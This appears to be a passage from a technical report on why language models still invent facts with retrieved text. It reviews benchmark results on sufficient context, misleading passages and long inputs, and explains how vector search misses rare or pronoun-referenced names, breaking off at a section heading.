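Browsing removed roughly three quarters of the errors for gpt-5-thinking and o3, and more for o4-mini. From memory, o4-mini did much worse than the larger o3, but with browsing it did slightly better than o3. Retrieval can make up for a poor memory, at least for people with a Wikipedia article, who are easy to find online. We can't infer from these results how well it would work for Ana Ruiz.

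Ordinary conversations were harder. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The newer model's responses contained nearly as many correct claims, an average of 7.2 compared with 7.7 for o3.

OpenAI has another test, PersonQA, which asks short questions about publicly available facts about people and counts incorrect answers as hallucinations. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3, which has stronger reasoning, and 48% for o4-mini. These models were tested without browsing. In a later system card for its ChatGPT agent, OpenAI noted that o3 did better on these tests with browsing on.

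### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, the most recent comparison across companies, measures how often a model guesses when it can't recall the answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The benchmark doesn't test biographies. Jackson and colleagues had a language model write its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in six fields.

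In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. Astra was running at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest before answering. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If each model answered 60% of the questions correctly, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, Opus 20, Carbon 4, and Argon fewer than 2.

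A low rate alone isn't a reason to choose a model. On the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintain, the lowest rate after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. When it couldn't get a question right, it almost never gave a wrong answer, but a model that small can't retain many facts. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a net score of 43. That implies wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, or roughly 73% of those it didn't get right.

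More reasoning made little difference to these scores. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its high reasoning setting and 43 at the next one up. Reasoning can help with a calculation, but it can't recover a birthday the model never retained.

Net scores have still risen quickly. When the test launched in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 54 on a revised version. Leading models still differ more than tenfold in how often they guess, so gaps in memory can't fully explain the guessing. Much of the difference probably comes from how each company trains its models to respond when they can't recall the answer.

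## Why models still invent facts when given source text

When OpenAI let its models browse the web, false claims in the biographies they wrote fell by roughly three quarters or more, but some remained. A search can miss the passage that holds the answer, or the model can misread that passage when the search finds it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished these failures by labelling whether the text retrieved for each question was enough to answer it.

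### What counts as enough text

Under their definition, a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the text. The answer must be the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, and the text must support every step of the reasoning. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't enough to give Bob's birthplace. It would be enough if the text also included the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

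The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a live system can use it without an answer key. But this also means that false text can count as sufficient, including the article that wrongly placed Ana Ruiz at Northway.

Questions about people who share a name are harder. When a question could refer to more than one person, Joren and colleagues require the text to show which person is meant and answer the question for that person. If the text supports several answers, it must include enough information to choose between them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish the country, because Texas also has a Paris, but a mention of Ali taking a train from there to Marseille shows that it is France.

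One of the paper's examples is looser than its rule for sufficient context. The question is which sport Mia plays, and the text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This counts as sufficient because the text has an answer for either Mia, although nothing in it shows which one the user means. By that standard, a question about "Ana Ruiz" would have sufficient context if the search returned the careers of both the banker and the chemist. A good reply would give both. A model that gave only one could be describing the wrong woman, so a model can still confuse two people when the text is sufficient.

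Joren and colleagues used a language model to label cases in bulk. They first labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, including hard ones where the text named the person in the question but didn't give the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label on 93% of them. Searching the text for the words of the correct answer, which a live system wouldn't have, agreed on 81%. With only 115 cases, Gemini's true accuracy could be about five points higher or lower.

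### Errors with enough text and with too little

The hand-labelled cases give the cleanest comparison because they don't depend on the rater. The text was sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Refused | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
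| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Poor retrieval increased guessing much more in some models than in others. Claude's wrong answers rose from 3.2% to 36.5% when the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Better retrieval wouldn't have removed all the errors, since four of the five models got at least one question in eight wrong even when the text did contain enough information. Sometimes the model failed to combine facts from several places or to do the arithmetic. In other cases, the source contradicted the answer key, so a faithful answer counted as wrong. Joren and colleagues often couldn't find the cause of these errors.

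They then ran the rater on three public question sets. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain mostly multi-hop questions. The text was sufficient to answer 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of the MuSiQue ones. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | FreshQA: sufficient | Insufficient | MuSiQue: sufficient | Insufficient | HotpotQA: sufficient | Insufficient |
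|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

Retrieved text also made models refuse less. Claude's refusals fell from 84.1% without it to 52% with it, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Models should refuse less when the text answers the question, and Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where refusing without an up-to-date source is sensible. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any text, useful or not, makes a model more likely to answer.

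Joren and colleagues report that the three larger models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient text, close to the 33–61% in the table. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the models took one missing link from the text and filled in the rest from parametric memory. The researchers think most of the correct answers came from memory alone, though the models still answered some questions correctly from insufficient text after the researchers removed those the models could answer without any documents. In this report's terms, these answers were true but not faithful.

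Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would therefore lose many right answers. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o answered about 71 of every 100 questions correctly, and the text was insufficient for about 34 of those 71. The rule would lose all 34 to prevent at most 21 wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, the rule could raise the score only if each wrong answer lost more than about 1.6 points. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should refuse.

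The calculation changes for people the model's training text barely covers. On the hand-labelled questions, models were right in only 8–23% of cases where the retrieved text was insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave four wrong answers for every right one in those cases, so refusing would have been better even at λ = 1. A question about Ana Ruiz is probably more like these questions than like a MuSiQue question built from Wikipedia.

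### Whether newer models refuse when they should

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, ran a similar test on 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question twice, once with sufficient text and once after altering the key information so that the text no longer held the answer. The models were supposed to rely strictly on the text. These are some of the average results:

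| Model | Answered without enough text | Refused despite enough text |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Most models still tended to answer rather than refuse. Olmo-3-7B looks safest by the first column, but it refused nearly half the questions it could have answered. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before replying, doubled Qwen3.6-27B's unsupported answers. On multi-hop questions, it answered 79% of those it should have refused. Reasoning also increased unsupported answers for most of the Qwen models, although it reduced the rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 32.1% to 17.3%. The first column includes correct answers from memory,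 so it overstates how often the models wrote falsehoods.

Instructions can greatly reduce invented facts when the source text has an obvious gap. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions about topics such as visas and university admission, with reference text that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts according to one judging model, and 85% according to a stronger one. After Mohammadi added a sentence telling it to answer only from the text and to point out gaps, the rate fell to between 0% and 2%. The rate for the much older Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 90% to under 10%.

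This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person. The results probably look better than those of Zhang and colleagues because a missing topic is easier to notice than an altered detail in a passage that otherwise fits the question.

Most of the errors that remained after the instruction were exaggerations. For example, where the text had "most programmes require 6.5", a model gave 6.5 as the score needed. The stronger judge found unsupported additions of this kind in 17–19% of the parts that the text did cover. In a biography, the same error could turn "was questioned by police" into "was charged".

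*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) uses 114 questions about fictional companies and people, so models can't rely on memory. None of the models tested scored above 90% overall. The test covers tables, calculations and combining facts as well as refusals, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model invents facts. But models still made reading errors when they had no memory of the subject to confuse with the text.

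### Passages about the wrong person or year

A search for one Ana Ruiz may return a true, well-written passage about another, a chemist. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such passages mislead a model. For each of 959 multiple-choice questions, they prepared three short texts: one with the right answer, a true one about a different person, place or year, and a false one about the right subject. The last two supported the same wrong answer. They tested each of six open-weight models on questions it could already answer correctly from memory.

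| Text given to the model | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True passage, wrong subject or year | 29.3% |
| False passage | 75.4% |
| True passage, wrong subject or year, plus the right passage | 0.9% |
| False passage, plus the right passage | 21.0% |

When true passages caused switches, the model had conflated two people or made the same error with a date or place. Adding the right passage nearly eliminated these switches, so a passage about the chemist is most likely to mislead the model when the search hasn't also retrieved one about the banker. But Wang and colleagues' passages explicitly identified their subjects. Real chunks often don't, and a model with no memory of Ruiz would have less knowledge to check them against.

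The models sometimes answered wrongly even when they could identify that a passage didn't apply to the question. When Wang and colleagues asked them separately whether a true passage applied, the models identified only 62.4% of the mismatches. When given only a passage they had identified as a mismatch, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable text roughly halved the errors, but mainly because they refused to answer more often, and it reduced accuracy even when the right passage was present.

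Similar passages do less harm when they contain no plausible wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* replaced two of five good passages with ones that ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. Among the questions the models answered, the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%.

Dates cause similar mix-ups. In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built for a RAG competition. It named *The Incredibles* as the best animated film at the 2004 Oscars. The film came out in 2004 but won in 2005. The 2004 award went to *Finding Nemo*.

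### Passages that contradict each other

Chen and colleagues also found two birth dates for Woody Allen in their search results, November 30 and December 1, 1935. The system's answer could be right or wrong depending on which date it retrieved. If a search returns both, the model has to detect the conflict before it can report it or search for a better source.

The order of the passages can change a model's answer. In Wang and colleagues' test, models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came before the right one, and 3.9% when it came after. A search program usually orders passages by how well they match the question, which has little to do with whether they are true.

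Conflicts are harder to spot when they are indirect. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, took groups of connected facts from a knowledge graph, altered some of them, and turned both versions into prose. A reader had to combine several facts to see some of the contradictions. GPT-4o-mini detected a conflict in 83.6% of the 1,080 pairs but located every contradiction in only 55.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 68.1% and 49.7%. Both models are now old. The location score is more informative because every pair contained a conflict, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100% for detection.

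Fact-checking systems have also done poorly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that none in one recent contest scored above 0.1 on claims with missing or conflicting evidence.

### Long texts

Retrieving more passages makes them more likely to include the answer, but also gives the model more to read. *SoK*, a review of RAG systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook relevant text in the middle of a long input.

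Long inputs may also increase fabrication. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested this with questions about entities that didn't exist, where any factual answer had to be invented. Most models fabricated more as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen3-Next-80B was an exception, with its fabrication rate falling from 40.9% to 15.2%.

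Some newer models handle long texts much better than others. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 scored at least 93.75% in every condition on questions that required two facts, while o3-mini ranged from 12.5% to 68.75%. The scores move in steps of 6.25 points, which suggests only 16 questions per condition. That is enough to show a difference between these two models but too few to measure a small effect of text length.

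### Memory against the text

Retrieved text can conflict with what a model learned in training (its parametric memory), and the model may follow either one. False passages supplied by Wang and colleagues overrode correct memories three times out of four. A model can also ignore a correct passage and write what its training made likely.

In 2024, Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues offered an account of what happens inside the model, together with a detector called ReDeEP. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads move information from earlier words to the current position, and some of them copy material from the retrieved passages. Feed-forward networks then add information stored in the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues measured both contributions as Llama models wrote their answers:

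- **Use of the text.** They took the retrieved words that a copying head attended to most, and calculated how close those words were in meaning to what the model was writing.
- **Use of memory.** They compared the model's predictions for the next word before and after each feed-forward network. A large change meant that the network had added a lot.

Unsupported parts of the answers tended to score low for use of the retrieved text and high for use of the model's memory. The proposed explanation is that the model uses too little of the retrieved passage and relies on stored associations instead. The models hallucinated less when Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks, which suggests that this pattern partly causes the errors.

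However, the signal measures faithfulness to the source text, so it can't by itself show whether an answer is true. The correct answers that Joren and colleagues' models gave from insufficient text would presumably produce much the same signal as inventions. Sun and colleagues studied small Llama models that are now old, so the balance may differ in current models.

### Whether one confirmed fact makes errors worse

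Partial evidence might be more dangerous than none, because it gives the model a plausible start to continue from memory. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) tested this on 160 questions that each required three facts. Claude Sonnet received the retrieved passages plus up to three of the facts. The results were 0.613 with none of the facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three. Lathkar concludes that a single confirmed fact "anchors" the model, which then fills in the remaining facts with more confident wrong answers.

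These numbers aren't rates of confident wrong answers. Lathkar calculated them as follows:

1. A program scored how confident each answer sounded. Fewer hedging phrases and more names raised the score.
2. Each question received a label showing whether graph retrieval had produced a better answer than vector search. Lathkar used this as a sign that the vector-search answer was unreliable.
3. The final figure is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the "unreliable" group sounded more confident than one from the other group. A value of 0.5 means that confidence and the label are unrelated.

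Lathkar labeled the questions before adding any facts and never updated the labels. A question stayed in the "unreliable" group even if the extra fact turned a bad answer into a good one, so a confident correct answer would raise the figure just as a confident wrong one would.

The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small. The p-values reported with the four figures test each one against 0.5, not against each other. With 99 questions in one group and 61 in the other, a standard formula gives each figure a standard error of about 0.045, slightly more than the rise of 0.043. A test that compared the two answers to each question could be more sensitive, but without such a test the rise can't support the claim.

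Lathkar's other results are mixed. On a fuller measure of confidence, the figure for the same Claude Sonnet answers fell from 0.616 to 0.589 with the first fact. For Claude Haiku, the first fact lowered the figure on the original measure and raised it on the fuller one. It lowered the figure for Llama 3.1 8B too. Lathkar also proposes a formula, the "Anchoring Threshold Law", which predicts a weaker rise for questions that need four facts, but the figure for those questions fell from 0.672 to 0.649.

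Even the basic link between confidence and unreliability was weak in a new sample of 200 three-fact questions with no added facts. The figure was 0.531, statistically indistinguishable from chance, compared with 0.702 on the original questions by the fuller measure. Lathkar attributes this to noisy labels caused by very short correct answers. The evidence is stronger that the figure fell to near chance for both Claude models, on both measures, once they had all three facts.

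There is stronger evidence that an earlier answer can anchor a later one. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) inserted a confident claim into the conversation, worded as the assistant's own, then gave the model evidence that didn't settle the question. Refusals fell by 31.9 percentage points for a Gemma model and 6.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss. But when a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss's refusals rose by 41.3 points, possibly because the model was refusing to confirm the claim.

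### Legal research tools

Legal research is a demanding test of RAG because legal publishers hold large, well-edited collections of cases and a lawyer can check each citation. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford audited tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, some of which the companies had advertised as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the test questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, or if it was true but cited a source that didn't support it.

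One answer applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case was real and had once been good law, so the error resembles answering a question from an accurate passage about the wrong year.

Those products have since changed, so the audit can't show how well they work now. Later tests of general models suggest that legal questions remain difficult. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave models only some of the statutes needed to answer a question. In 72.1% of cases, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, detected that evidence was missing. Qwen3-32B did so in 54.4%.

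*HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult test with several turns of conversation, compares models with and without web search. These are its hallucination rates:

| Model | Legal cases | With search | Research questions | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5% | 35.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

Search cut Claude's errors by almost two thirds on research questions, but by only about a quarter on legal cases. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases. Both models are about a year old, and neither had access to a legal publisher's database in this test.

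## How vector search picks passages, and how it loses the person asked about

Many RAG systems choose passages by vector search, which keeps no separate record of whom each passage is about. It can therefore return a passage about the wrong person and miss one about the person asked about.

### From documents to the top k chunks

The operator's software cuts documents into chunks that often overlap, so the last sentence or two of one chunk appear again at the start of the next. An encoder, a model trained to place questions near the passages that answer them, then turns each chunk into an embedding. The software runs the encoder once on each chunk and stores the embeddings.

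When a question arrives, an encoder embeds it too. The usual measure of how close it is to each chunk is cosine similarity. For a question q and a chunk c, it is

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

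Comparing a question with every chunk is slow. DPR, an influential system from 2020, searches about 20 million passages, each represented by 768 numbers, according to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026). Comparing a question with all of them would take about 15 billion multiplications. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour lookup, which groups or links similar embeddings in advance and checks only the most promising ones. This is much faster but occasionally misses a chunk that a full comparison would have found.

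Finally, the software passes the k highest-scoring chunks to the language model. In practice, k ranges from about 5 to 50. A chunk ranked k + 1 has no effect on the answer, however close its score was. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the search returns k chunks even if the store contains nothing about the person, and then all of them are about someone or something else.

### Ana Ruiz on two axes

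If an embedding had only two numbers, one could measure how strongly a text is about the name Ana Ruiz and the other how strongly it is about someone's past career. The question "Where did Ana Ruiz of Harbor Bank work before 2019?" is about both, so its embedding might be (0.7, 0.7).

| Passage | Name | Career | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the chemist's career | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
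| A: "Ana Ruiz became Harbor Bank's finance director in 2019." | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| B: "She had spent seven years at Northway." | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

With k = 2, the model receives only passages C and A. Neither contains the word "Northway", so the model could easily answer "Corvin Laboratories". The wrong woman's passage ranks first because it combines the right name with a list of past jobs, which makes it closely resemble the question.

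Real embeddings have a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), and no dimension is labeled "name". A name affects many of the numbers, which also encode the rest of the chunk, so an engineer can't simply give the name more weight.

### Chunks that lose the name

Passage B ranks last because it uses "she" instead of the person's name. A one-sentence overlap would fix this if Passage A came directly before Passage B in the article. But a long profile may name its subject in the first line and use a pronoun for the next twenty paragraphs, which is too far for any ordinary overlap to cover.

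Longer chunks are more likely to include the name, but then one embedding has to represent more facts. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, worked out the effect in a simplified model where each document is a list of items. The chance that a random irrelevant document outscores the right one is roughly

$$e^{-d/n}$$

up to constants, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of items in the document. Longer documents make such accidents more likely, and so does a bigger store, since each added document is another chance for one. When the researchers mixed about a million web passages into a collection of scientific papers, recall@10 fell by roughly 20%. (Recall@10 is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first ten results.)

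### Rare names

A chunk can include the name and still rank too low. In 2021, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, tested DPR on plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They compared it with BM25, a keyword method that counts the question's words in each passage and gives rare words more weight. These are the shares of questions for which the top 20 passages contained the answer:

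| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Where was [person] born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Where was [person] educated? | 26.4% | 73.1% |
| Who is [person]'s child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |
| Average of 24 question types | 49.7% | 72.0% |

On an older set of questions like those in its training data, DPR had beaten BM25 by 80.1% to 64.4%. It also did well on famous people, but its accuracy dropped quickly as names became rarer. A plot of the embeddings suggests this happened because the encoder captured that a passage was about a birthplace much better than whose birthplace it was. Passages that answered birthplace questions were clustered together. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this problem "entity blindness".

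Training DPR on birthplace questions raised its accuracy on them to about 74%, even for names that weren't in the training questions. But its accuracy on the older questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

Newer encoders have superseded DPR and are much better overall, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RPDR* that they still have trouble with rare names. The table shows the share of questions for which the answer appeared in the top 10 passages. "Rare" entities have a frequency of 10 to 100, and "famous" ones more than 10,000. PopQA and EntityQuestions are sets of short factual questions, and EntityQuestions comes from the 2021 study.

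| Method | PopQA: rare | Famous | EntityQuestions: rare | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| BGE | 53.9% | 82.4% | 44.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 88.7% | 49.3% | 70.5% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% |

On PopQA, NV-Embed finds the answer for nine in ten questions about famous entities but only a little over half of those about rare ones. BM25, a keyword search method, does about 8 points better on the rare ones. On EntityQuestions the two are level, so keyword search no longer always has the advantage on rare names. The test is lenient because it counts a search as successful if the answer's words appear anywhere in the results, so when the answer is "London", a passage about a different Londoner counts.

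RPDR is an encoder that Zhang and colleagues retrained on extra questions about rare entities. They kept only questions whose text a second model could reconstruct from the embedding, because they expected these to be easier to learn from. The retrained encoder was better at telling apart names like John X and John XIX, but still handled unusual spellings poorly.

Some entities seem to be hard to find whatever the question. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) searched for entities that have Wikipedia articles, using related entities as queries, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. They ranked each target against 799 unrelated entities. With Contriever, a widely used encoder, targets reached the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The queries weren't real questions and some of the relations may be loose, so this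 isn't an error rate for users. The more useful finding is that a small program could predict from an entity's embedding how often searches would miss it, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78. An operator could run such a check before anyone asks a question.

### Sets of documents that are hard to return together

In the two-axis example, passage C lies between A and B, so if both axes run from 0 to 1, no question can score both A and B above C. A third axis, say for banking, could make this possible.

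Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit of this kind. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents in a store of n, some question should score those k above all the others by at least a fixed gap. Each set then needs its own question embedding, and any two of these must be a minimum distance apart. Only so many points fit around a sphere at that distance, so more sets require more dimensions. With a gap of g, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

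$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 2/g)}$$

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, this gives at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

The larger figures exceed the dimensions of current embeddings, which have at most about 4,096, but they are for a gap that no embedding could achieve. Wang, Yin and colleagues report in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that the widest possible gap in a large store is about 1/√k for sets of k. For sets of 100 that is 0.1, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible in any number of dimensions. At an attainable gap of 0.05, the bound for sets of 100 falls to 275 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues also showed that the number of dimensions needed for the widest gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, which helps explain how short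 embeddings can serve large stores.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, which is closer to questions about people. It has 50,000 invented profiles, each listing just under 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two people are right each time. All the right answers come from the same 46 people, in nearly every possible pairing. A person could do this with a text search, but embedding models did very badly:

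| Method | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embed | 1.6% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| GritLM 7B | 2.4% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 23.1% | 34.6% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 90.4% | 93.6% |

The theorem doesn't explain these results. It requires only 9 dimensions for pairs from 50,000 documents, and the models have 1,000 or more. Archish S and colleagues point out that 5 would be enough if the gap could be arbitrarily small. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-person version into 12 dimensions by adjusting the numbers directly, and concluded that the models must have other weaknesses.

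One likely weakness is the step that embeds the question. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) left the document embeddings of 20 datasets unchanged and used the known answers to calculate the best possible embedding for each question. With these embeddings, recall reached at least 95% on nearly all the datasets, while real encoders rarely passed 50% and were often under 25%. Good question embeddings therefore exist for nearly all the datasets, but encoders may not be able to work them out from the question's words alone, so some of the fault may still lie in how the documents are embedded.

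Training on similar questions has had limited success. Weller and colleagues trained on material that wasn't in the test, which raised recall@10 on LIMIT to only 2.8%. Archish S and colleagues reached about 40% by training on one part of LIMIT and testing on another, but their encoder's recall@100 on ordinary web questions dropped by more than 40%. Wikum and colleagues trained Qwen3 on their own split of LIMIT until it got every training question right, but it found only 6.8% of the right people for new questions.

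Some research still attributes search failures to embeddings with too few dimensions. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches and attributed 40.2% of them to this cause. However, its hardest queries needed 256 dimensions, and most current embeddings have more than that.

### Complete lists and counts

Answering "Which of Harbor Bank's executives came from Northway?" or "How many came from Northway?" requires every relevant chunk. If 30 executives qualify, each in a separate chunk, and the search retrieves only 10 chunks (k = 10), the model can name at most 10 of them. It can't tell from those chunks that there are 20 more, so even if it counts carefully, it will give the wrong number. A question such as "Has Ana Ruiz ever worked abroad?" has the same problem when the answer is no, because confirming that requires her whole record.

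A limit on how many documents a search returns can exclude most of the relevant ones. In one dataset that Wikum and colleagues used, about COVID-19 research, the median question has 529 relevant documents, so even a perfect search that returned 100 of them would have a recall of only 19%. Better embeddings can't recover the rest.

### Adding keyword search

Hybrid search runs a keyword search alongside the vector search and merges the two ranked lists. LIMIT's creators recommend it, according to VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*. It suits rare names because keyword methods such as BM25 give rare words the most weight. In a similar approach, Zhang and colleagues sent each question to either RPDR or BM25, depending on the question's characteristics, and reported a 4.6% improvement over RPDR alone.

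Keyword search fails when the wording differs. Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 LIMIT profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3's, leaving BM25 behind most of the embedding models. Keyword search also wouldn't retrieve Passage B, which contains neither "Ruiz" nor "Harbor". When two result lists share the same k places, a good chunk from one can displace a good chunk from the other.

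Two newer methods build word matching into the model:

- **Learned sparse retrieval** gives each text a weight for every word in a vocabulary, with most weights at zero. *Milco* (2025) reached 73.5% recall@100 on LIMIT this way.
- **Multi-vector retrieval** keeps a separate embedding for each word or piece of a word, so "Ruiz" in the question can match "Ruiz" in the chunk directly. A method in *No More K-means* (2026) reached 78.6% recall@5 on LIMIT, where the single-vector models it tested stayed below 5%.

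Multi-vector models also seem to lose less of their earlier performance when trained further. In a test by Archish S and colleagues, training on LIMIT-like data reduced their recall on web questions by only about 1%. They need more storage and computing time, though, because a 100-word chunk requires at least 100 embeddings instead of one.

### Reranking

A reranker is a second model that takes the question and the candidate chunks together and reorders the chunks by relevance. It can compare details that a single embedding fails to distinguish. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles from the small version of LIMIT, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while the best embedding model had a recall@2 of 54.3%.

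A reranker is too slow to run on a whole store, so it normally works on the first 100 or so results and can't recover anything the first search missed. On the full version of LIMIT, a perfect reranker would find only 10% of the right people from Gemini Embed's top 100, compared with 93.6% from BM25's. A reranker also has trouble with Passage B, because nothing in it shows who "she" is.

### Returning more chunks

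Raising k to 3 would bring Passage B to the model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, retrieving 20 passages instead of 10 raised NV-Embed's success on PopQA's rare entities from 55.0% to 62.3%. But Wikum and colleagues found that single-vector encoders still performed below what their indexes could support, even with 100 results.

Very long inputs can increase fabrication, but twenty 100-word chunks come to only 2,000 words, so the bigger risk is probably that the extra chunks describe other people called Ana Ruiz. That risk may be worth accepting if one of the extra chunks is the right passage, since true passages about the wrong subject rarely misled models that also had the right passage.

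### Putting the name back into the chunk

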